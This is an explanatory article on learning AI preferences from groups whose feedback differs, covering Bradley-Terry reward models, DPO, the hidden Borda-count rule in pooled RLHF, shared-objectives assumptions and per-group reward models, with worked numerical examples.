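# Learning preferences from several human groups whose feedback differs

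## Why not pool feedback from different groups?

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgements of their outputs. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. But a nurse and a patient may prefer different explanations of a diagnosis, and supporters of rival parties may prefer different summaries of a tax plan. Learning from several groups means using such choices to estimate what each group wants, often without knowing who belongs to which group, and then training one or more systems that account for the differences.

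In the simpler practice, developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one scoring function to them, as if a single person had made every choice. This has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, according to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Where evaluators disagree, the fitted function still gives each answer one score, so it settles the disagreement by a rule that nobody chose. Identifying that rule requires a little of the mathematics behind training.

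### From comparisons to a trained system

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to 2011, when two research teams independently proposed that a learning system infer its goal from judgements that one behaviour is better than another, instead of using a hand-written numerical score. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, came a decade later, with large language models.

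*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of such feedback. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma. Another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source, and the annotator (the person giving the feedback) preferred that answer. This choice can be checked against a fact, but many others rest only on taste or conviction.

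To turn choices into scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer $y$ a number $r(y)$, its reward, and makes the chance of preferring one answer to another depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%; a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 8 gives 99.97%. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. The model also can't represent the reply "I cannot compare these", which practitioners usually discard, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*.

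A reward model is a learned function that supplies these numbers for answers nobody has judged. Developers typically build one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a single score. They train it to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

The system under training is the policy, written $\pi$: a rule that gives each possible answer to a request a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

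$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for differing from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the same system before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the policy could come to favor strange answers on which the reward model is unreliable. The best policy has a closed form, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so if one answer's reward is $d$ units higher than another's, its odds against the other are $e^{d/\beta}$ times what they were under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

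Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this formula backwards. If each reward function determines a best policy, then each policy implies a reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ up to a constant. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the method known as DPO, which trains the policy on the comparisons directly by minimising the average of

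$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes in passing that DPO and the many methods related to it still assume one reward for everybody.

### Annotators, groups, objectives and weights

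Suppose a cooking website asks its readers which of two dinner recipes they prefer. Each reader who answers is an annotator. A group is a set of annotators whom the modeller treats as having one reward function. Parents cooking on weeknights might form one group and hobby cooks another. Objectives are the criteria for judging a recipe, here speed and flavour. Weights express how much a group cares about each objective. Parents might put 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on flavour, and hobby cooks the reverse. If the site stores "parent" or "hobby cook" with each answer, it has group labels.

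Parents and hobby cooks can agree completely about which recipe is quicker and which is tastier and still choose differently, because they weigh speed and taste differently. They can also disagree about what tastes good, in which case no weighting of a shared flavour score will explain their choices. Pooling ignores both which group gave the feedback and which of these two kinds of disagreement is present.

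### A majority that cares a little and a minority that cares a lot

Take two answers, A and B. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 2 units of reward and the other 30% prefer B by 8. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards. A randomly drawn person then picks A with probability

$$0.7\,\sigma(2) + 0.3\,\sigma(-8) \approx 0.7 \times 0.881 + 0.3 \times 0.0003 \approx 0.617.$$

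A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices must match the 0.617 probability of choosing A, so it gives A a reward $\log(0.617/0.383) \approx 0.48$ higher than B's. But people's actual reward differences average $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 8 = -1.0$, which favours B.

The reversal happens because the curve $\sigma$ is nearly flat at its ends. Someone who prefers B by 3 units already chooses it 95% of the time, so a stronger preference can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points. If the minority's preference were 3 units instead of 8, the pooled chance of choosing A would be 0.631, hardly different from 0.617, yet the average reward would favour A by 0.5. Training then enlarges the error. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on the pooled reward multiplies the odds of A against B by about 116, whereas training on the average reward would divide them by about 22,000.

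*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar hypothetical case. A company builds a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most customers get slightly tidier answers, but some poorer students never learn how they could pay for college.

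Averaging rewards across people assumes that their rewards can be compared, so that one person's 8 units may outweigh the 2 units of several others. Choices alone don't justify this assumption. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a reward gap reflects how consistently a person chooses, and a person can be perfectly consistent about something that matters little to them, such as British over American spelling. If we rescale each person's rewards so that the answer they prefer gets 1 and the other gets 0, the average in the example favours A, 0.7 to 0.3. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that every user's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, which makes them comparable. For a reader who accepts that the average makes sense, the example shows that a pooled fit can favour a different answer than the average does, but it doesn't prove that B is the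 right answer.

The pooled score cannot be corrected afterwards if the comparisons are anonymous, because a different population could have produced the same data. Suppose that everyone in a second population prefers A by 0.48. This population also chooses A 61.7% of the time, and here the average favours A. No number of anonymous comparisons will distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a result of this kind for people who choose without noise, using two populations that both split 50-50 and whose average rewards have opposite signs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with reward, given at least two answers and two types of user. The problem would not arise if the choice curve were a straight line, because the average choice rate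 would then determine the average preference, but the Bradley-Terry curve is not straight.

### When every pooled choice is 50-50

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options in which opposing preferences cancel out when pooled. Half the population ranks A above B above C, with rewards 1, ½ and 0. The other half ranks them in reverse, with rewards 0, ½ and 1. The pooled choices split 50-50 on every pair, so a pooled reward model gives all three options the same score. Chance variation in a finite dataset, or an arbitrary tie-break, may then result in A or C, either of which gives half the people a reward of 0.

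If the feedback had kept its group labels, we could have fitted a separate reward function to each group and seen that B gives everyone a reward of ½. Zhong and colleagues point out that B would then be selected by rules that favour even outcomes, such as the egalitarian rule, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group.

The example shows that pooling loses information. The same 50-50 figures would arise if everybody were indifferent among the three options. They would also arise if half the people gave B a reward of 1 and the other two options 0, while the other half gave B 0 and the other two options 1, and in that population B is not a compromise. The example supports choosing B less than it may seem to. Adding up the two groups' rewards, as a utilitarian would, produces a three-way tie whether or not the feedback is labelled by group. A policy that tosses a fair coin between A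 and C gives each group an expected reward of ½, the same as B, so even an egalitarian who counts expected reward has no reason to favour B over the coin.

### The voting rule inside a pooled reward model

The rule by which pooling settles disagreements turns out to have a name. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model; the identity of the annotator is the obvious case. They proved that Bradley-Terry learning with hidden context ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of an option is the average, over all the options it could meet, of the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it:

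$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, $p(a,b)$ is the pooled chance of choosing $a$ over $b$, and an option meeting itself counts as ½. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give any option any score. Under those conditions the learned reward of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$.

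The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in the reward $\hat r(a)$ of any one option cannot improve the loss, so the derivative with respect to $\hat r(a)$ is zero. Writing that condition out gives

$$\sum_{c}\sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c} p(a,c).$$

The right side is the Borda count of $a$, up to a constant factor. The left side is the total share of wins that the fitted rewards predict for $a$. With only one reward per option, the fit can't match the win rate for every pair when people disagree, but it does match each option's total. The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every option, so an option with more wins must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that one set of rewards had generated the choices. The newer work drops that assumption.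 Shirali and colleagues show that the answers whose probability DPO raises most, relative to the reference model, are likewise those with the highest Borda count.

With only two options, the one that wins the majority of pooled choices has the higher Borda count, which explains the result for A and B above. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options, where 60% of people value X at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values Z at 2. People always choose the option they value more.

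| Option | Average reward | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.0 | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 0.57 |
| Y | 2.8 | 40% against X, 90% against Z | 0.60 |
| Z | 2.0 | 40% against X, 10% against Y | 0.33 |

X has by far the highest average, and a majority prefers it to each rival, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. The pooled model still ranks Y first because Y beats Z so heavily. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select a Condorcet winner among the defects that RLHF inherits from Borda.

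Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. Borda favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support, as Halpern and colleagues put it, and tends to demote options that some people love and others cannot stand. That may be a sensible way to treat a divided public, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The usual complaint is that the results are bland. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader: one strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and one mildly prefers medium length. Short and long tie for the highest average reward, but Borda puts medium first. By the Bradley-Terry formula, medium wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative, but a low $\beta$ can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

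The pooled ranking also depends on how often developers show each answer. Shirali and colleagues give a case with two equally common types of user and three answers, whose average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third answer makes up 2% of those shown, the pooled ranking puts the second answer first, in agreement with the average rewards. When its share rises to 4%, the first answer overtakes the second. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not help because the calculation already assumes an infinite amount. They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Borda ranked "not too likely" first, though it was only the second or third preference of each political group, and a modest change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the winner. The survey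 records real disagreement, though its options are very different from chatbot answers.

The theorem describes actual reward models only roughly. Developers often reduce several annotators' choices to a majority vote before fitting, and this replaces Borda with Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins. A real reward model also scores all answers with one set of parameters, so it cannot adjust each score freely. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, for some populations, a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the answer will rank one answer above another that everybody prefers, which Borda never does.

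### How much harm does pooling do?

Pooling sometimes does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled ranking agrees with the average reward whenever people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild further condition. Disagreement of this kind behaves like noise, but problems arise when some options divide people much more than others, as the Pell Grant does.

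They also ran an experiment on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The requests in the two sets were different enough to reveal which standard applied, so they hid the standard by having a language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. Then they trained reward models on each kind of label and on the mixture, and tested them on 187 pairs, each with a safe answer and a harmful one that a trick prompt, or jailbreak, had drawn from a chatbot. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the model trained on harmlessness alone in 3.7%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the pooled model scored the more helpful answer higher 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. The mechanism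 is the same as in the theorem, even though the hidden groups were labelling standards rather than kinds of people, the labels were partly synthetic, and the underlying model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, is old.

Gölz and colleagues study how much average utility pooling can lose. Pooling fits what they call a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. In their model, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a larger $\eta$ means that people choose the higher-utility option more reliably. Without the penalty for drift, the worst-case distortion of pooled RLHF is at least about $\eta$ and at most of the order of $\eta^2$. With a limit on drift, it can grow exponentially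 in $\eta$. Their analysis gives the same results for DPO.

These are worst cases over all conceivable populations, so they do not predict the result for a typical one. Part of the loss would also occur without the Bradley-Terry fit. If each person supplies one anonymous comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\eta/2$ on some population. At $\eta = 5$ the exact bound is about 2.5, so every method achieves no more than two fifths of the attainable average for some population. One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the $\eta/2$ bound. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time, in pooled comparisons, to those of any other policy.

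Doing better requires information that pooled comparisons lack. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons each person must supply before the average can be recovered. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* keeps the choices anonymous and adds the time each annotator took to decide. Shirali and colleagues improve on DPO when they know only that two comparisons came from the same person. Zhong and colleagues assume that every comparison is labeled with its group.

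## What does it mean for groups to share the same objectives?

The shared-objectives assumption is that every group would give an answer the same score on each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and that groups differ only in how they combine the scores. Parents and hobby cooks would fit this assumption if they differed only in how they weigh speed and taste.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, write the assumption as a formula. There are $m$ objectives with reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_m$, and $N$ groups. Group $n$ has its own weights $\alpha_1^{(n)},\dots,\alpha_m^{(n)}$ and its own exponent $p^{(n)} \le 1$. Its reward for an answer $y$ is

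$$r^{(n)}(y) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i^{(n)}\, r_i(y)^{\,p^{(n)}}\Big)^{1/p^{(n)}}.$$

The objective rewards $r_i$ have no group index, so they are the same for every group. Xiong and Singh regard them as the inherent value of the answer and the weights as subjective. They also expect people to find it easier to compare two essays on clarity or correctness than overall, which is a practical reason to use objectives.

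### From the weighted average to the worst objective

The exponent $p$ controls how far a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. At $p = 1$ the formula is an ordinary weighted average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. The weights don't affect this limit, provided that none is zero.

Suppose answer X scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, while answer Y scores 0.5 and 0.8. A group with $p = 1$ and weights (0.8, 0.2) gives X a reward of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$ and Y a reward of 0.56, so it prefers X. A group with $p = 1$ and weights (0.3, 0.7) gives X 0.48 and Y 0.71, so it prefers Y. The preference switches at a helpfulness weight of 5/9. Under the worst-objective rule, X gets 0.3 and Y gets 0.5, so every group prefers Y whatever its weights.

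Between these extremes, the group with weights (0.8, 0.2) prefers X until $p$ drops to about −2.35. A preference for Y can therefore come from a large weight on harmlessness or from a strong dislike of low scores on any objective, and we cannot tell which from this one comparison.

Any exponent other than 1 also needs a zero point for each objective, which comparisons do not supply. Adding 0.5 to the harmlessness scores of both answers would not affect Bradley-Terry comparisons or the answers' ranking by weighted average. But the lowest scores would become 0.8 for X and 0.5 for Y, so the worst-objective rule would switch to X. Xiong and Singh require non-negative rewards and set each objective's average reward under a known baseline policy to a known constant. This gives the formula a definite value, but the constant is a convention that cannot be checked with comparison data.

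### What the assumption saves and what it rules out

Suppose a model describes each answer by 1,000 numerical features, and each reward function is a weighted sum of them. Separate reward functions for ten groups require 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 parameters. If the groups share three objectives, the objectives require 3,000 parameters and each group adds only two, because its three weights on the objectives sum to one. The total is 3,020, or 3,030 if each group also has its own exponent. An eleventh group adds two weights instead of 1,000 parameters.

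The saving is even larger if every annotator counts as a group. For a thousand annotators, sharing objectives takes 5,000 numbers instead of a million. But sharing saves nothing with only three groups and three objectives, because it takes 3,006 numbers and separate rewards take 3,000.

The assumption that groups share the same objectives rules out some patterns of choice. If X scores higher than Y on every objective, no group can prefer Y, whatever its weights or exponent. With $p = 1$, if groups with helpfulness weights of 0.2 and 0.8 both prefer X, then a group with a weight of 0.5 must prefer X too, since its reward is an average of theirs. A group that consistently breaks either rule is responding to something the listed objectives leave out, or is scoring them differently.

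### Overall choices do not reveal the objectives

Suppose annotators report only which answer they prefer overall, and $p = 1$. Put the parameters of the objective rewards in the columns of a matrix $V$ and group $n$'s weights in a vector $w_n$. The group's choices depend only on the product $Vw_n$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_n) = Vw_n,$$

so a model with the mixed objectives $VR$ and the adjusted weights $R^{-1}w_n$ predicts exactly the same choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for a method that lets weights be negative. Unlimited data would fix the space that the objectives span, if the groups' weights vary enough, but not the objectives themselves.

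Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one rules out some mixtures, but many remain. Here $h$ is helpfulness and $k$ is harmlessness. The three models below all give X and Y the same rewards as in the earlier example. The first group's rewards are 0.78 for X and 0.56 for Y, and the second group's are 0.48 for X and 0.71 for Y.

| Objectives | Scores of X | Scores of Y | First group's weights | Second group's weights |
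|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ and $k$ | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| $0.8h+0.2k$ and $0.3h+0.7k$ | 0.78, 0.48 | 0.56, 0.71 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| $1.2h-0.2k$ and $0.3h+0.7k$ | 1.02, 0.48 | 0.44, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0, 1 |

In the first model, both groups care about both objectives. In the second, each group cares about only one. Which model is used doesn't matter for predicting choices, but it can matter for building a policy. The answer with the higher minimum score is Y in the first two models and X in the third. If a developer inferred objectives from overall choices and then trained a chatbot to maximize its lowest score across them, the result would depend partly on which model the fitting procedure happened to produce.

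Several methods for personalising chatbots nevertheless learn their objectives from overall choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a family of these methods with the same form as the $p = 1$ model, in which each learned objective is meant to capture a style such as conciseness or formality. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likewise suggests reading each learned feature as a criterion that people use, and counts it as an advantage that raters never have to name their criteria. This is an advantage for prediction, but where the weights can take any sign, a feature that looks like conciseness in one fit may be a blend of conciseness and politeness in another that predicts equally well. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable $R$ can give a column of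 $V$ any degree of similarity to a named concept without changing any prediction.

### Asking about each objective

Asking annotators about each objective separately removes the ambiguity. If they judge which answer is more helpful, and then which is less harmful, the developer can fit a reward model to each set of judgements. A blend of helpfulness and harmlessness would mispredict the helpfulness judgements, so the data rule it out. Only the weights remain unknown, and the developer can estimate them from annotators' overall choices. For X against Y, a helpfulness weight of $\alpha$ gives log-odds of $0.4\alpha - 0.5(1-\alpha)$, so each rate of choosing X corresponds to one value of $\alpha$. Xiong and Singh instead estimate the weights from which objective a group reports as showing the greatest difference.

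A weight learned this way, such as 0.7 on harmlessness, reflects both how much people value the objective and how noisily they judge it. Bradley-Terry rewards depend on annotators' consistency, so if annotators are less consistent about harm than about helpfulness, the fitted harm scores will lie closer together. Harm will then need a larger weight to explain the same overall choices.

Another approach is to ask a single question but accept more answers. Drago and colleagues let the annotator say that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable. "Incomparable" is informative if it means that each option is better on some objective. In their model, the score for preferring the first option is half the sum of the differences in objective reward, and the score for preferring the second is the negative of that. The score for "incomparable"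 rises with the spread of the differences. X and Y differ by +0.4 on helpfulness and −0.5 on harmlessness, so the sum is close to zero but the spread is wide, which favours "incomparable" over either preference.

Drago and colleagues proved that, with two objectives, allowing the reply "incomparable" determines the rewards except for which objective is which and an unknown scale for how strongly they conflict. With three or more, a continuous family of rotations and reflections fits equally well, because the model depends only on the sum and spread of the reward differences, and these transformations preserve both. The extra reply therefore reduces the ambiguity about how the objectives are mixed but does not remove it. The proof also requires varied comparisons, with at least 500,500 distinct feature differences when there are 1,000 features. It covers a single expert who answers "incomparable"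 because objectives conflict, whereas real annotators may also give that answer because the request is unclear.

### Weaker and rival assumptions

Zhong and colleagues make a weaker assumption than shared objectives. Each recorded group has its own linear reward, and the groups' parameter vectors need only lie in a common space of few dimensions, which the algorithm has to find. With 1,000 features, ten groups and three dimensions, this takes 3,030 numbers (3,000 for the space and three coordinates for each group), so it reduces the count almost as much as shared objectives do. The coordinates have no names and may be negative. When the only data are overall choices, assuming only the space loses little, because those choices could never determine more than the space. Naming the objectives gives each dimension a meaning, which brings the requirement that no group wants less of any objective.

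That requirement can be restrictive. If some people like long answers and others like short ones, non-negative weights on a single "length" objective can't represent both, so the model needs "long" and "short" as two objectives. Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 users with conflicting tastes and compared their method, which allows negative weights, with LoRe, a 2025 method that does not. With one objective, LoRe predicted 51% of new choices, barely better than guessing, while their method predicted 89%. With two objectives, LoRe did about as well as their method.

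At the other extreme, a modeller can treat each group's reward as a separate objective, so that there are as many objectives as groups and each group puts a weight of one on its own objective. Xiong and Singh describe earlier work on several groups, including Zhong and colleagues', as this special case of learning from several objectives. Such a model can fit any set of group rewards, so no data could contradict it. The shared-objectives formula is testable only when there are fewer objectives than groups, or when someone fixes in advance what each objective measures.

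Groups might also share only their prohibitions. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of drivers who obey the same speed limits but prefer different routes. Their algorithm sorts unlabelled behaviour into types with different weights and infers which places are forbidden to all. They tested it on 20 simulated routes across a six-by-six grid, half by travellers who liked grass and half by travellers who liked rocks. It identified the forbidden water tiles, but it also marked some permitted tiles as forbidden because no traveller had crossed them, so groups that avoid the same thing do not necessarily agree that it is bad.

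### When groups disagree about what counts as harmful

Xiong and Singh assume in their experiments that groups score objectives alike. They simulate two groups by applying different exponents and targets to the same public reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, so the results cannot show whether real groups agree on these scores.

Now suppose the groups do not share the same objectives. Y is a cautious answer with a moralising tone, and a third group has weights (0.3, 0.7) but finds the tone demeaning, so it scores Y's harmlessness at 0.2 instead of 0.8. Its rewards are 0.48 for X and $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.29$ for Y, so it prefers X. A model with shared objectives can fit this choice only by giving the group a helpfulness weight above 5/9. The model then wrongly implies that the group cares less about harmlessness than helpfulness, and a policy trained on those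 weights may give the group more answers it considers harmful.

Groups can score answers differently and still share the same objectives. Suppose each group's harmlessness score is $a + b\,r(y)$, where $r$ is common to all groups and $b$ is positive. If two groups differ only in $a$, one rates every answer more severely, but their comparisons between answers are the same. If they differ in $b$, changing the weights can compensate. The assumption of shared objectives fails when no such adjustment turns one group's scores into another's. The clearest case is when two groups rank the same answers in different orders.

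Psychologists face the same question when they give a test to people from different cultures. A test has measurement invariance if its items measure the same thing in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weaker version, metric invariance, which lets groups differ in their baseline but not in how strongly the trait affects their answers. Something like metric invariance is enough for weighted averages. The worst-objective rule also requires common baselines, because a shift in one objective can change which score is lowest.

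### Do groups agree when they rate one objective?

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Most requests were borderline. Features of the request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Personal traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained about 2%, or 7% when the traits could interact.

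The small share for traits is mildly reassuring, but interactions between traits and content are more relevant, because a trait that only raises or lowers all of a person's ratings doesn't change how those ratings compare with each other. Li and colleagues found several statistically significant but small interactions. People who leaned towards authority and power, rather than universalism and benevolence, reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to harm to children.

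They also had GPT-4.1 predict each person's ratings of 50 requests from ratings of the other 100. The average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.196 using that person's own ratings and 0.254 using everyone's average. People evidently differ in ways that carry over to new requests. But part of the gain may come from habits in using the scale, such as never going above 60, and these would not change which of two requests someone finds more harmful.

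Groups also differ by type of harm. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, and analysed the ratings from 637 raters. They simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the group would probably flag as unsafe and the others would not. Women flagged 9 to 14 such images in each of three categories (biased, violent and explicit), and they also flagged most of the images that men did. Women would produce this pattern if they were stricter than men about everything, and they could be stricter while sharing the same objective.

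The results for age are harder to explain by a uniform difference in strictness. Generation Z raters flagged more biased images than older raters did, but age made no large difference for violent or explicit ones. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 biased images that the remaining raters would have passed. This suggests disagreement about what is harmful, but it isn't conclusive. If more of the biased images lay near the threshold for flagging, a uniform difference in strictness would show up mainly among them.

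People given the same definitions can still disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany used five defined criteria to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but gender had no significant effect on helpfulness ratings. Men and women could differ in their average ratings and still rank the answers the same way. Low agreement within groups is a more serious concern. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings among people of the same gender, political leaning or ethnicity. With this much disagreement, a single toxicity score is only a rough approximation even for one group.

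Splitting an objective into narrower ones can sometimes preserve the assumption that groups share the same objectives. Groups that disagree about harm may still agree about which images are violent and which are sexual, and differ only in how much each matters. Violence and sexual content can then serve as the shared objectives instead of harm. The interactions that Li and colleagues found would fit this account. Splitting requires extra parameters and more questions for annotators, and it won't help if people disagree about whether a particular image is a stereotype.

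### A test by held-out prediction

Choices about which answer is better overall cannot, on their own, show whether groups share a harm objective. Suppose the groups share a helpfulness function but each has its own harmlessness function, with 1,000 free parameters. We can then reproduce any total reward a group might have by adjusting its harmlessness function, so the model is as flexible as one with entirely separate rewards. To test whether the groups share a harm objective, we need every group to compare answers specifically on harm, preferably using the same answers.

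With those data, a developer can fit one harmlessness reward to everyone's harm comparisons and a separate one to each group's, then test which better predicts that group's comparisons on requests used in neither fit. If the groups share the objective, the common reward should do at least as well, since it is fitted to more data. If the separate rewards reliably do better, the groups do not share the objective. The common reward is then a pooled reward model for harm and, like any pooled reward model, combines the groups' differing judgments through a hidden voting rule.

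Two further checks help prevent misreading the result. The first is to predict a group's comparisons using another group's reward. If that reward predicts them just as well, an apparent gain from using the group's own reward means little. The second is to add an artificial disagreement to the data and confirm that the method detects it. Without this check, a result favoring the common reward might mean only that each group supplied too few comparisons to reveal a difference.

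Eldagla and colleagues ran a test with both checks, though on individuals' overall choices rather than groups' judgements of one objective. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and fitted the model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a larger dataset from five countries. Removing the personal part changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points. On both datasets, a person's own reward predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other person's, whereas in the simulated population it did better by 40 points. When they planted two opposed groups in PRISM's data, accuracy on the planted preference rose from 54% to 83%.

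So the method could have found a strong disagreement like the planted one, but it found nothing useful in the real choices. This is a reason not to assume that individual weights will improve predictions on these datasets. People's preferences may still differ, because the method represents answers only by the internal features of one existing reward model, and it may miss differences that are weaker or that those features don't capture. Li and colleagues did find a benefit from fitting individuals, but they had 100 direct ratings of a single objective from each person.

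Held-out data do not protect against a flaw that affects the whole dataset. While testing LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code formatted rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred answers as ordinary text. A model could therefore pick the preferred answer by its punctuation in both the training and held-out pairs. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

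## How are rewards learned when each comparison carries a group label?

If every comparison carries a group label, a developer can fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. No hidden voting rule settles disagreements between groups, because each model fits only one group. But a group that supplied few comparisons gets an unreliable reward model. Sharing part of the model across groups can let one group's comparisons improve another's estimate, but it can also make the groups appear more similar than they are.

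### A separate reward model for each group

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, share nothing between reward models. They train simulated robots instead of chatbots. Two or more teachers, each of which we can treat as a group, repeatedly pick the better of two short clips of a robot. In most of the experiments, the teachers are programs with known preferences. For a running robot called the cheetah, teacher A puts more weight on speed and teacher B on saving energy.

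A clip lasts 50 steps, and its reward is the sum of the rewards for the steps. The Bradley-Terry model for teacher $j$ is then

$$P_j(c_1 \succ c_0) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in c_1}\hat r_j(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\in c_0}\hat r_j(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is its action. Each $\hat r_j$ comes from a small neural network fitted to teacher $j$'s choices alone.

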